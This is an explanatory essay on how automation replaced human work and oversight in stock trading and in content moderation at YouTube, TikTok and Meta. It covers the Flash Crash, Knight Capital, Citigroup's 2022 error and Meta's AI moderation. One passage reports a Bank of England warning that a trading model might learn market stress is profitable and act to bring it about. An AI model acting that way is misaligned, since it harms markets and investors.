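Each stock on the NYSE had a specialist, a dealer who stood at a fixed post and ran the auction in that stock. Floor brokers walked over with their customers' orders. The specialist kept the list of waiting orders, matched buyers with sellers, and had a duty to trade with the firm's own money when nobody else would. In return, the specialist earned part of the bid-ask spread, the gap between a dealer's buying price and higher selling price. Nasdaq, the other large US market, had no floor. Its dealers posted competing prices on screens, and brokers telephoned them to trade.

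The first machines on the trading floor carried messages. In 1976 the NYSE introduced a system called DOT, which sent small orders from brokers' offices straight to the specialist's post. Nobody had to walk these orders across the floor, but the specialist still made the trade. In 1984 Nasdaq began executing small orders automatically at the best price any dealer was quoting.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a fund follows a formula for selling index futures (contracts whose value follows a whole stock index) as prices fall. People placed many of those orders by hand, so the problem was less automated trading than many people following the same rule at once. Human dealers were not always a good backup either. Many on Nasdaq stopped answering their phones, and in 1988 Nasdaq made its automatic system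 compulsory for them. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, examined the role of index futures and their trading systems (CFTC 1988).

Electronic networks that matched buyers and sellers without a dealer grew quickly in the 1990s. The NYSE automated more slowly. Until 2003, its specialists had to update the best available price by hand. A federal rule that took full effect in 2007 then protected only prices that a computer could trade against immediately, so quotes that needed a specialist's response lost business to faster markets. The NYSE made automatic execution the normal method at about that time. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the average small order on the NYSE took 10.1 seconds to execute in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. The exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from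 79% to 25% over the same period.

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. By 2010 it made up about 70% of daily US volume, the research firm Aite estimated in Euromoney's *Markets*. Banks also needed fewer traders. Goldman Sachs had 600 people on its New York share-trading desk in 2000 and two by 2017, *MIT Technology Review* reported, with about 200 computer engineers supporting the programs that had replaced the rest. The tools that brought specialists more orders in 1976 led within a generation to systems that did the work of specialists and traders, though nobody seems to have planned this at the time.

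### What automation did to the cost of a trade

Suppose the best buying and selling prices for a share average $100, and an investor pays $100.02. The effective spread is twice the two-cent difference, to represent buying and later selling, divided by the average price, which gives 4 basis points (hundredths of a percent). *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) also measures how much of this spread the seller keeps. If the average price rises to $100.01 within a second, the seller has lost half the gain, and 2 basis points remain. The distinction matters because spreads can narrow when dealers make less profit or when they lose less to better-informed traders.

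In 2003 the NYSE began updating prices automatically in some stocks before others, so researchers could test how automation affects spreads by comparing stocks that had changed with stocks that were still waiting. Algorithmic trading increased, and both quoted and effective spreads narrowed for large companies. This is fairly strong evidence that automation caused the narrowing, since the timing of the change did not depend on how well each stock was trading.

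Specialists also seem to have charged more than they needed to. *Relation between Bid-Ask Spread, Impact and Volatility in Double Auction Markets* compares spreads with the amount by which trades move prices, which is the main risk a dealer must cover. Among the 155 most active NYSE stocks in 2005, spreads were about 1.3 basis points wider than this risk explained. The study attributes the excess to the specialists' privileged position, and the excess was smaller in electronic markets.

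Older evidence favours floor trading. *Automated Versus Floor Trading* (2000) compares similar companies on the automated Paris exchange and the NYSE, and finds that trading cost about 14 basis points more in Paris, or $14 on a $10,000 order, after adjustment for several differences between the markets. No adjustment can cover every difference between France and the United States, but early electronic markets were not always cheaper.

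Automation also explains only part of the fall in US trading costs. Nasdaq spreads dropped sharply after 1997, when the SEC made dealers let customers' orders compete with their own prices. In 2001 US exchanges started quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which allowed spreads to fall further. Still, the 2003 comparison suggests that automation itself benefited investors in large companies.

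### Two months without a floor

By 2020 the NYSE was the only US stock exchange with a trading floor, and about 80% of its volume was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). The floor closed on 23 March because of COVID-19, the same month YouTube began to rely more on machines to moderate videos. It partly reopened on 26 May.

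The closure let researchers measure what the remaining people had contributed. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE stocks with similar Nasdaq stocks, which have no trading floor. It used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the Nasdaq group from the change in the NYSE group so that the pandemic's effect on both would cancel out. Spreads widened in the stocks that lost the floor. Pricing errors, the temporary gaps between a trade's price and the stock's estimated underlying value, grew by 2–6%, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* (2023).

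The effects were largest around the auctions that open and close the trading day, according to an earlier version of the study quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* Those auctions bring together large orders that depend on one another, so they are less routine than midday trading. Brogaard and colleagues also studied two partial reopenings of the floor, and think people pass on useful information when they meet in person. Clients can also give a floor broker some discretion over when to trade.

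In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the closing auction, which handled more than 10% of all trading. Floor brokers could enter orders in its last ten minutes, when almost nobody else could. Hu and Murphy found that closing prices became more efficient once the floor shut. A later version of the paper traces the earlier inefficiency to large last-minute orders, which caused moves in closing prices that tended to reverse afterwards.

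Both findings may be right, because people on the floor had both skill and special privileges. A broker's judgment could help trading around an auction while the broker's late access made the final price worse. The date complicates both studies, though, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also announced enormous support for financial markets on 23 March. Even carefully matched NYSE and Nasdaq companies may have responded differently to that news.

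The closure of the NYSE floor did not remove every person from trading. *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means* (Bentsen, Greene and Kolchin, 2020) discusses how designated market makers, the specialists' successors, could no longer run auctions by hand on the floor. Their firms kept trading electronically from elsewhere. The NYSE's own study found that floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day. The exchange had an interest in that result, and it lost little market share because of the closure, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*. The floor's measured benefit was real but small, and it came from people doing the least routine part of the work. This evidence does not show how well people handle a machine that goes wrong.

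### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, published that September, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

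That rule worked badly in a panic. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program sold faster in response, as if this activity meant the market could absorb more, and finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similar order, using some manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account. A person decided how much human judgment to use in each sale, and the one on 6 May used very little.

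The E-mini fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in it for five seconds, because the next trades would have moved the price too far. The pause was long enough to interrupt the loop between volume and selling, though far too short for a person to diagnose the market. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The sale continued until about 2:51, when prices were already rising.

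Trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They could see prices collapsing across many markets but not why. Some wondered whether their data were wrong, and others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel one half of a pair of trades. Keeping the systems off was sensible for each firm. But with so many buyers gone, some orders met only stub quotes, prices as low as a cent that dealers posted to satisfy a duty to quote without expecting to trade. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before.

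Not everyone accepts that the mutual fund's order was the main trigger. The Chicago exchange pointed out that the order was a small share of the day's volume. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing deceptive E-mini orders on the same day as the fund's order. According to the regulators' timeline, which is less controversial, the automatic pause came 13 minutes after the sale began, before people had found an explanation.

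### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed on US exchanges. Part of its business was splitting customers' orders into smaller pieces and sending them to the market. In July 2012 it was installing new code for this on eight servers, but a technician missed one, and no second person checked the work. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

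Power Peg originally stopped sending pieces of a customer's order once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and never retested the old code. So when the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August 2012, the eighth server kept sending new orders after the original ones had been filled. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second.

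From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the order router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. No one acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

Once trading began, senior staff could see a large and unexpected position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it. The screen also lagged when volume was high, and the account mixed trades from several sources, which made the cause hard to trace. Staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

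Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses worse. Knight eventually stopped the orders, although the SEC did not specify how in its account. The firm was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the malfunction.

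Faster diagnosis would have helped, but other protections were much simpler. The SEC notes that a second check of the installation could have found the missed server. A limit connected to the order router could have stopped the trading even if no one understood the code. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in another trading group, so it knew how to build one.

### Citigroup's basket, 2 May 2022

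Ten years later, Citigroup's London business had many of the controls that Knight lacked, including automatic limits, alerts, and two teams watching for trouble. On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader there meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the value in dollars. At about $7,684 per unit, this created an order for $444 billion across 349 stocks, more than 7,000 times the intended size.

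The trader did check the size. But a data feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 for the index, and the field the trader relied on showed −58,000,000, which looked correct. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a single pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but it showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft warnings, which a trader could dismiss with one click without reading them, and this trader did. The most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that correctly gave the total as about $196 billion. This is a severe example of people passing warnings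 without absorbing them, though it can't show how often the traders on that desk did so.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, shows how the order passed through the bank's systems.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them before trading | 58 | $248 billion |
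| Trading system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The values don't add up exactly because of rounding. Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the mistaken order, some of it only after sales had begun. The bank was also lucky in its choice of algorithm, which spread the sales over the rest of the day. After 14 minutes the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it had received. The selling program in the Flash Crash, by contrast, had sped up as the market grew busier.

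The human monitors contributed almost nothing. Within six seconds of the first sales, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on a screen. The team that normally watched the screen was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass the alerts on. As European share prices fell, the covering desk telephoned other traders and searched the news for the cause, unaware that it was on the desk's own system. A second team, whose filter hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts, emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the sale ended, and sent a reminder four hours later.

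The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while looking at a risk screen to check a colleague's work. The screen showed that the bank was about $800 million short when it should have been more than $1 billion long. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the rest of the order at 9:10:30. Human intervention therefore ended the incident, but it came from the person who had made the error and depended partly on luck. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

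A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole basket at 8:56. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the bank didn't extend it to London until 11 days afterward. A $4 billion limit is crude, because it would still let through an order for 50 times the intended $58 million. To catch mistakes of that size, the bank still needs a smaller limit or a warning that people read.

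Limits also weaken when no one maintains them. In March 2020, because the pandemic had made markets volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%. No one reviewed the change until after the 2022 incident. In another system, traders changed a maximum order value 985 times in about a year without the required approval, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of large UK banks.

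### Limits, tests and kill switches

Each of these failures happened too fast for anyone to approve orders one by one. Regulators have instead moved human decisions to before trading starts, with powers to intervene in an emergency. The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to the markets must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. They must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

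Knight was already subject to this rule in 2012, and that March its chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had processes for complying. Nobody noticed this drafting mistake. Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order router itself failed. The $12 million penalty was the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). A certificate can become as routine as any other approval, so it matters whether somebody has tested the failure it is supposed to rule out.

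European rules are more specific about what people must do. RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018, requires firms to test trading algorithms away from live markets and introduce them cautiously. Firms must check orders against limits on price, value and volume before sending them. If someone wants to send an order that a limit has blocked, risk staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. The rule thus reserves human approval for rare cases in which people have time to consider the order.

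RTS 6 also requires the trader responsible and staff in an independent risk function to watch trading as it happens. Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate, more than 7,000 unwanted trades could occur in five seconds, so alerts can't replace automatic limits. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. This lets staff stop the orders before investigating the cause, which Knight's staff did not do.

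The Citigroup case shows that a duty to monitor can achieve little. According to the FCA, Citigroup set up its second monitoring team in 2018 to meet the requirement for independent real-time monitoring. The team was in place and the alerts arrived, but neither affected the outcome. The bank had also tested its systems one at a time and had not followed an order through all of them, a test that might have revealed both the missing limit and the filter. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the monitors had the power to act but lacked the knowledge to recognize that they should.

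The US introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of the previous year. They now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%, except late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The Flash Crash did not trigger them because the overall fall was too small. Since 2013 a separate system has kept trades in each stock within a moving price band and paused the stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge. The pause gives people time to look for news, correct errors and send new orders.

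The Chicago exchange kept its trading pauses very short. After the Flash Crash, an advisory committee concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In December 2018 the exchange paused stock index futures several times for ten seconds each. During these pauses it accepted orders with a stated price but rejected orders to trade at any price, according to investingLive's *Statement from the Chicago mercantile Exchnage on the ES drop*. Many algorithms therefore had their orders refused.

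Halts can also do damage. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual stocks and funds nearly 1,300 times. Because traders could not buy or sell some of the shares that funds owned, they struggled to value the funds, many of which traded far below what their holdings were worth. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had twice ended trading early. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. The US market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020 without apparent harm of this kind, so the size of the fall that triggers a halt and the length of the halt probably matter more than whether a market has a breaker.

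Machine learning makes some of these controls harder to apply. An engineer can test a fixed set of trading rules once, and again after each change. A model that keeps learning from the market may change without anyone installing new code, so the firm has to decide how much change requires another test. Still, in a Bank of England and FCA survey of UK financial companies published in November 2024, only 2% of reported AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered all of finance, not just trading.

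In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms using similar models or data might all trade in the same direction under stress. It also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. A firm could use a kill function to stop its own model, but if many firms did so at once, they would also withdraw their offers to buy, as trading firms did on 6 May 2010.

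## Content moderation moves from human reviewers to AI, 2016 to 2026

Content moderation rarely allows a rule as simple as a bank's cap on order size, which a computer can enforce without knowing why anyone placed the order. A video of a killing may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another, so platforms long relied on people to tell the difference. They first used software to find posts for reviewers to judge, and then to remove the clearest violations without human review. By 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was also using language models for much of the judging.

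Automation removes harmful posts sooner and spares people some very unpleasant work. Meta's figures show no overall loss of accuracy up to June 2026. But nearly all the numbers come from the companies, and some of Meta's staff say too few people remain to handle the difficult cases that Meta promised to leave to them.

### From upload to appeal

Moderation has four main steps: detection, ranking, human review and appeal. On YouTube, detection starts when somebody tries to publish a video. Software compares the video with digital fingerprints of videos YouTube has already removed. A classifier, a program trained on reviewers' past decisions, estimates whether the video breaks a rule. Users can also flag videos, and YouTube says they did so more than 30 million times in the last three months of 2017.

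Ranking determines which cases reviewers see first, and a post at the bottom of a long queue can stay up as long as one that nobody flagged. YouTube gives priority to flags from selected charities and government agencies because those flags lead to action more often than those from other users. Facebook said in 2020 that its software ordered the queue by how fast a post was spreading, how harmful it might be and how likely it was to break the rules.

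The reviewer can remove a video, restrict it to adults, switch off features such as sharing, or leave it alone if it has educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value. Creators get a warning for their first violation and strikes for later ones. Three strikes within 90 days end the channel. Creators can appeal, and a person then reviews the case again.

Software began to remove posts by itself where human judgment seemed least necessary. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. When software removes an exact copy of a video that a reviewer has already rejected, it only repeats the reviewer's decision. Spam was another early candidate for automatic removal. Today YouTube's software can act on any video without human review if its confidence is high enough, although YouTube says that in most cases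 the software only flags a video and a trained reviewer decides what to do with it.

The platform has to choose how high a post's score must be for automatic removal. Suppose 1,000 posts get very high scores and 980 of them break the rules, while another 1,000 get middling scores and 600 of them break the rules. With reviewers, the platform can remove the high scorers automatically and send the middling ones to people. If the reviewers make no mistakes, it removes only 20 harmless posts. Without reviewers, it can leave the middling posts up and miss 600 violations, or take them down and remove another 400 harmless posts.

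### YouTube sends its reviewers home, 2020

In March 2020, COVID-19 led YouTube to send home many of its roughly 10,000 reviewers. It could either limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could check or let its software remove more videos without review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that the company chose the second option, knowing that some of the removed videos would be harmless. It accepted the most mistakes in violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. To soften the effect, it gave no strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

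The table combines YouTube's reinstatement rates with removal figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) and appeal figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
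| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Both the number of appeals and their success rate roughly doubled, so YouTube restored about four times as many videos. The restored videos were only 1.4% of those it had removed, which is close to a minimum for the error rate because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If the other removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube would have removed more than 5 million harmless videos. That estimate is surely too high, since people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal. The true number is between these two estimates, and the appeals data can't narrow the range much.

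YouTube said that in a normal quarter its reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged. If they cleared 2 million and the platform removed 6 million, they were rejecting at least a quarter of the flags. Polish caseworkers, by comparison, changed fewer than 4% of the profiles their program recommended. YouTube's reviewers were clearly doing more than approving the software's choices, though an override rate can't show that they were right.

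This episode, which people often call a natural experiment, was an imperfect one. YouTube lowered its standard for removal at the same time as it lost reviewers, so some of the extra mistakes came from its decision to be cautious. The pandemic also changed what people uploaded, and the first-quarter figures include the last weeks of March, when reviewers had already begun to leave.

By September YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Appeals had made the mistakes visible, and the company still had trained reviewers it could use. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn’t be as precise as humans", and that people were especially useful for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Removals later fell well below their peak, to about 5.6 million in the third quarter of 2022, according to Google (2022).

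### TikTok cuts its moderators, 2024 to 2026

A platform that dismisses its moderators can't easily return to human review. In October 2024 TikTok laid off several hundred people in Malaysia, many of them moderators. In July 2025 moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace their team of about 150 with AI and outside contractors. A month later, TikTok announced that hundreds of jobs in London were at risk. Unions objected that the AI was immature and that users would be less safe, according to OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation*, a machine-written digest of news coverage. Most of that coverage recorded no harm, but it appeared within a day or so of the announcement, too early for there to be much harm to record.

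TikTok defended the change by citing the share of removals made by automation, which it put at about 80% in October 2024 and above 85% by August 2025. This share shows how far software has replaced people, but not how well the software works. Suppose software removes 80 posts and people remove 20. The automated share would rise to about 85% if the software improved and found 33 more violations, if it wrongly removed 33 harmless posts as well, or if the company cut its reviewers and they removed 14 posts instead of 20.

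The cuts continued in 2026. In July TikTok dismissed trust and safety staff in Singapore, and reportedly in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). An employee who kept her job said about 20 posts had gone in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring* (2026). The same month TikTok announced plans to cut about 300 jobs in Dublin, most in trust and safety. It mentioned new technology and "business partnerships". *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter about misinformation published by RMIT, an Australian university, interprets the partnerships as possible outsourcing.

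*TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by August the Dublin plan included 320 new posts, and that the loss of about 300 workers was a net figure. *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports another round of lay-offs in September. The job numbers therefore combine work that went to machines with work that probably went to people in other places or at other companies, who may be cheaper and have less say. The fall of 600 in staff at TikTok's Irish company (*TikTok's Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise*, The Irish Times, 2026) is even harder to interpret because it covers employees of every kind.

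### What machines do better

Moderation can injure the people who do it, whereas pilots and traders mostly wanted to keep their jobs and were not usually harmed by the work. The Repost describes reviewers who watched beheadings, child sexual abuse and people being skinned alive. An ordinary user can scroll past such a video, but a moderator may have to watch to the end to find the exact violation. Doctors diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 140 former moderators at one consultancy. At another, some moderators became addicted to graphic material, and others drifted towards extreme views after reading so much hate speech and misinformation.

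Employers have tried gentler measures to protect reviewers. Meta offers counselling under a 2020 US legal settlement and lets reviewers blur images or remove the colour, although a recent Australian study casts doubt on how well this works. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta removed more than 20 million Facebook and Instagram posts for violent and graphic content. Having people look at every one of those posts would harm some reviewers, and judging AI moderation only by its mistakes leaves out this harm.

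Speed is another advantage. Mohan said in Input's *YouTube’s AI moderators flag far more videos than humans do* that more than half of the videos YouTube removed in its record quarter had no views. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) puts the share at 42%. By either figure, software stopped millions of videos before anyone saw them. Reviewers could hardly do the same unless YouTube held new uploads until someone could check them.

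Language models also cover far more languages. Meta (2026) says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. Meta can also add capacity in a language when demand rises, without finding and training people who speak it. When no human reviewer reads the language someone writes in, their posts may go unreviewed without AI.

The older mixture of software and people was not very accurate either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the share of correct removals at just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so about one removed post in ten should have stayed up. Meta says the wrongly removed posts were less than 0.1% of everything people posted. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and even 0.01% of 200 billion would be 20 million wrongly removed posts.

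### Meta's pledges, March 2026

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its moderation "over the next few years" and that the company would rely less on outside vendors. Staff at vendors such as Accenture had reviewed posts for Meta for years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In the same announcement, Meta still presented AI as an aid to people, writing that it "doesn't replace human judgment" but helps to apply it more consistently, and that people would "remain at the center".

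Both statements can be true if "human judgment" means writing the rules, training the models and deciding the hardest cases, while machines apply the rules to everything else. The contractors' job was to apply the rules, so the promise gave them little protection.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) makes more specific commitments. AI would take the lead only after consistently outperforming the existing systems in all of Meta's tests, which compare its decisions with those of the most experienced reviewers. People would make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and handle reports to the police. Meta would continue to monitor each model after deployment, and planned to strengthen its own team of specialists.

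According to Meta, the early results were promising. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of accounts impersonating the most-copied celebrities fell by over 80%. Spotting patterns across many accounts helps a great deal in all these areas, so the results are weaker evidence of how well AI moderates satire or political speech, where the meaning of a single post is in dispute.

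### Half of the review requests

Three months later, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests Meta used to send to people. For some types of content, Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% by the end of the year. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the plans, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the story.

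A review request is a post or advertisement waiting for a decision. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) and some other headlines treated the figure as a share of employees. Halving the requests need not halve the staff, because the remaining cases may take longer, or a company may cut more people than the change in workload justifies.

Still, this was a larger step than the number of requests suggests. Earlier classifiers reduced the number of posts that reached a reviewer. The language models took over posts that the classifiers would have left to a person, in many cases presumably because they were unsure. This was not necessarily reckless, since Agarwal and colleagues expected people to add little to a strong model in fact-checking. But that task required no training, whereas a moderator may have local knowledge, such as the slang of a particular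 town.

Meta's stated reason was quality. In its tests, the language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The newspaper's sources emphasised the savings, which could reach billions of dollars a year at a time when Meta was spending heavily on AI. Meta denied that this was the main purpose. The two motives are compatible, and Meta was cutting costs elsewhere. It eliminated about 8,000 jobs that spring and moved another 7,000 employees, as The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports. Its leaders had planned to shrink teams by 60% before Mark Zuckerberg changed his mind, according to Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*.

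"13% fewer mistakes" is a relative figure. If people get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the models get 8.7 wrong. The average error rate can also fall while the rate for one group rises. Suppose that 95% of posts are in major languages, where the error rate falls from 10% to 8%, and 5% are in smaller languages, where it rises from 10% to 22%. The overall rate is again 8.7%, although speakers of the smaller languages face more than twice as many mistakes as before. These numbers are invented, but Meta gave its average without a breakdown by language, so a similar pattern is possible.

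It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Meta gave the same two percentages in June and again in November, when it called them the result of its latest tests. Those tests may have produced identical numbers, or Meta may have repeated the old ones.

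The models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. YouTube trained its classifiers the same way, and in 2020 it called human review necessary for that training. As people decide fewer cases, they produce fewer examples of how to treat new insults or kinds of scam. If the best reviewers leave and nobody replaces them, a moderation system could lose its source of skill, as Bainbridge feared automated plants would.

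### Skeleton teams

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that "skeleton teams" were trying to moderate enormous platforms, and one employee who tried to raise a problem with certain teams found that they no longer existed. By their account, the AI often missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected, even if they knew someone at Meta. The company denied that its moderation was dysfunctional, cited its test results and pointed out that people can appeal.

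The table sets Meta's March pledges against what came out afterwards.

| Pledge | Company data or statements | Anonymous testimony | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes the lead only after doing better in all tests | 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, on average | Rollout too fast, with too few measures of performance | Test results by language; which model Meta tested |
| A gradual, careful change over several years | Meta describes testing at each phase | Half of review requests replaced by June; cuts above 90% planned for some content | Whether Meta has reached 90% |
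| People make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts | Users can still appeal | Much harder to reach someone able to help | How many appeals a person reads, for how long, and how many succeed |
| A stronger in-house team of specialists | No figures with the pledge | "Skeleton teams"; some teams disbanded | Number of specialists before and after |
| Continuous monitoring of accuracy | About 91% of removals correct on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Harmless posts still disappear or become hard to find | Accuracy since June 2026 |

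The testimony conflicts most directly with the pledge to strengthen the specialist team. Meta could largely resolve this by publishing how many specialists it employs. Meta had announced its cuts to vendors, so they don't break that pledge. One contractor in Dublin, which did both moderation and AI training, planned to cut 720 jobs, according to The Repost. The pace is harder to judge. Replacing half of all review requests by June looks quick for a change that was supposed to take years, though Meta had begun testing the models in 2025.

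Employees who speak to a newspaper may be unusually unhappy, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs have reason to dislike the new system. But staff described similar problems to two newspapers five months apart, though some may have spoken to both. Meta has at least as strong an interest in how the change looks, and it chose the tests and the results it published.

Its best evidence is the accuracy of removals in the first half of 2026, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. The share of removals that were correct rose on Instagram from a little over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92%, and stayed about the same on Facebook. If language models had been making removals much worse, these figures should have fallen. However, the figures end in June, and the employees were speaking in November. They also cover only removals, so a harmless post that the models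 left up but hid from almost everyone, as one insider in The Decoder's account says they sometimes do, would not count as an error.

Meta's figures on missed violations are harder to interpret. It estimates prevalence, roughly the share of views that go to prohibited content. For nudity on Facebook, prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models. But Meta was also changing how it measured prevalence. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that AI would help with the measurement from the next report onward. It also says that nudity on Instagram had appeared to rise by about 0.03 percentage points because of changes to how reviewers were trained and did their work. A change in labelling alone had therefore moved the estimate about as much as the improvement that Meta attributes to its models.

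If AI both removes posts and labels the samples used for the statistics, the two systems may miss the same types of abuse, which would then stay on the platform uncounted. People need to label at least part of the sample to catch this, and Meta has not made clear how much of it people still label.

### The Instagram takeovers

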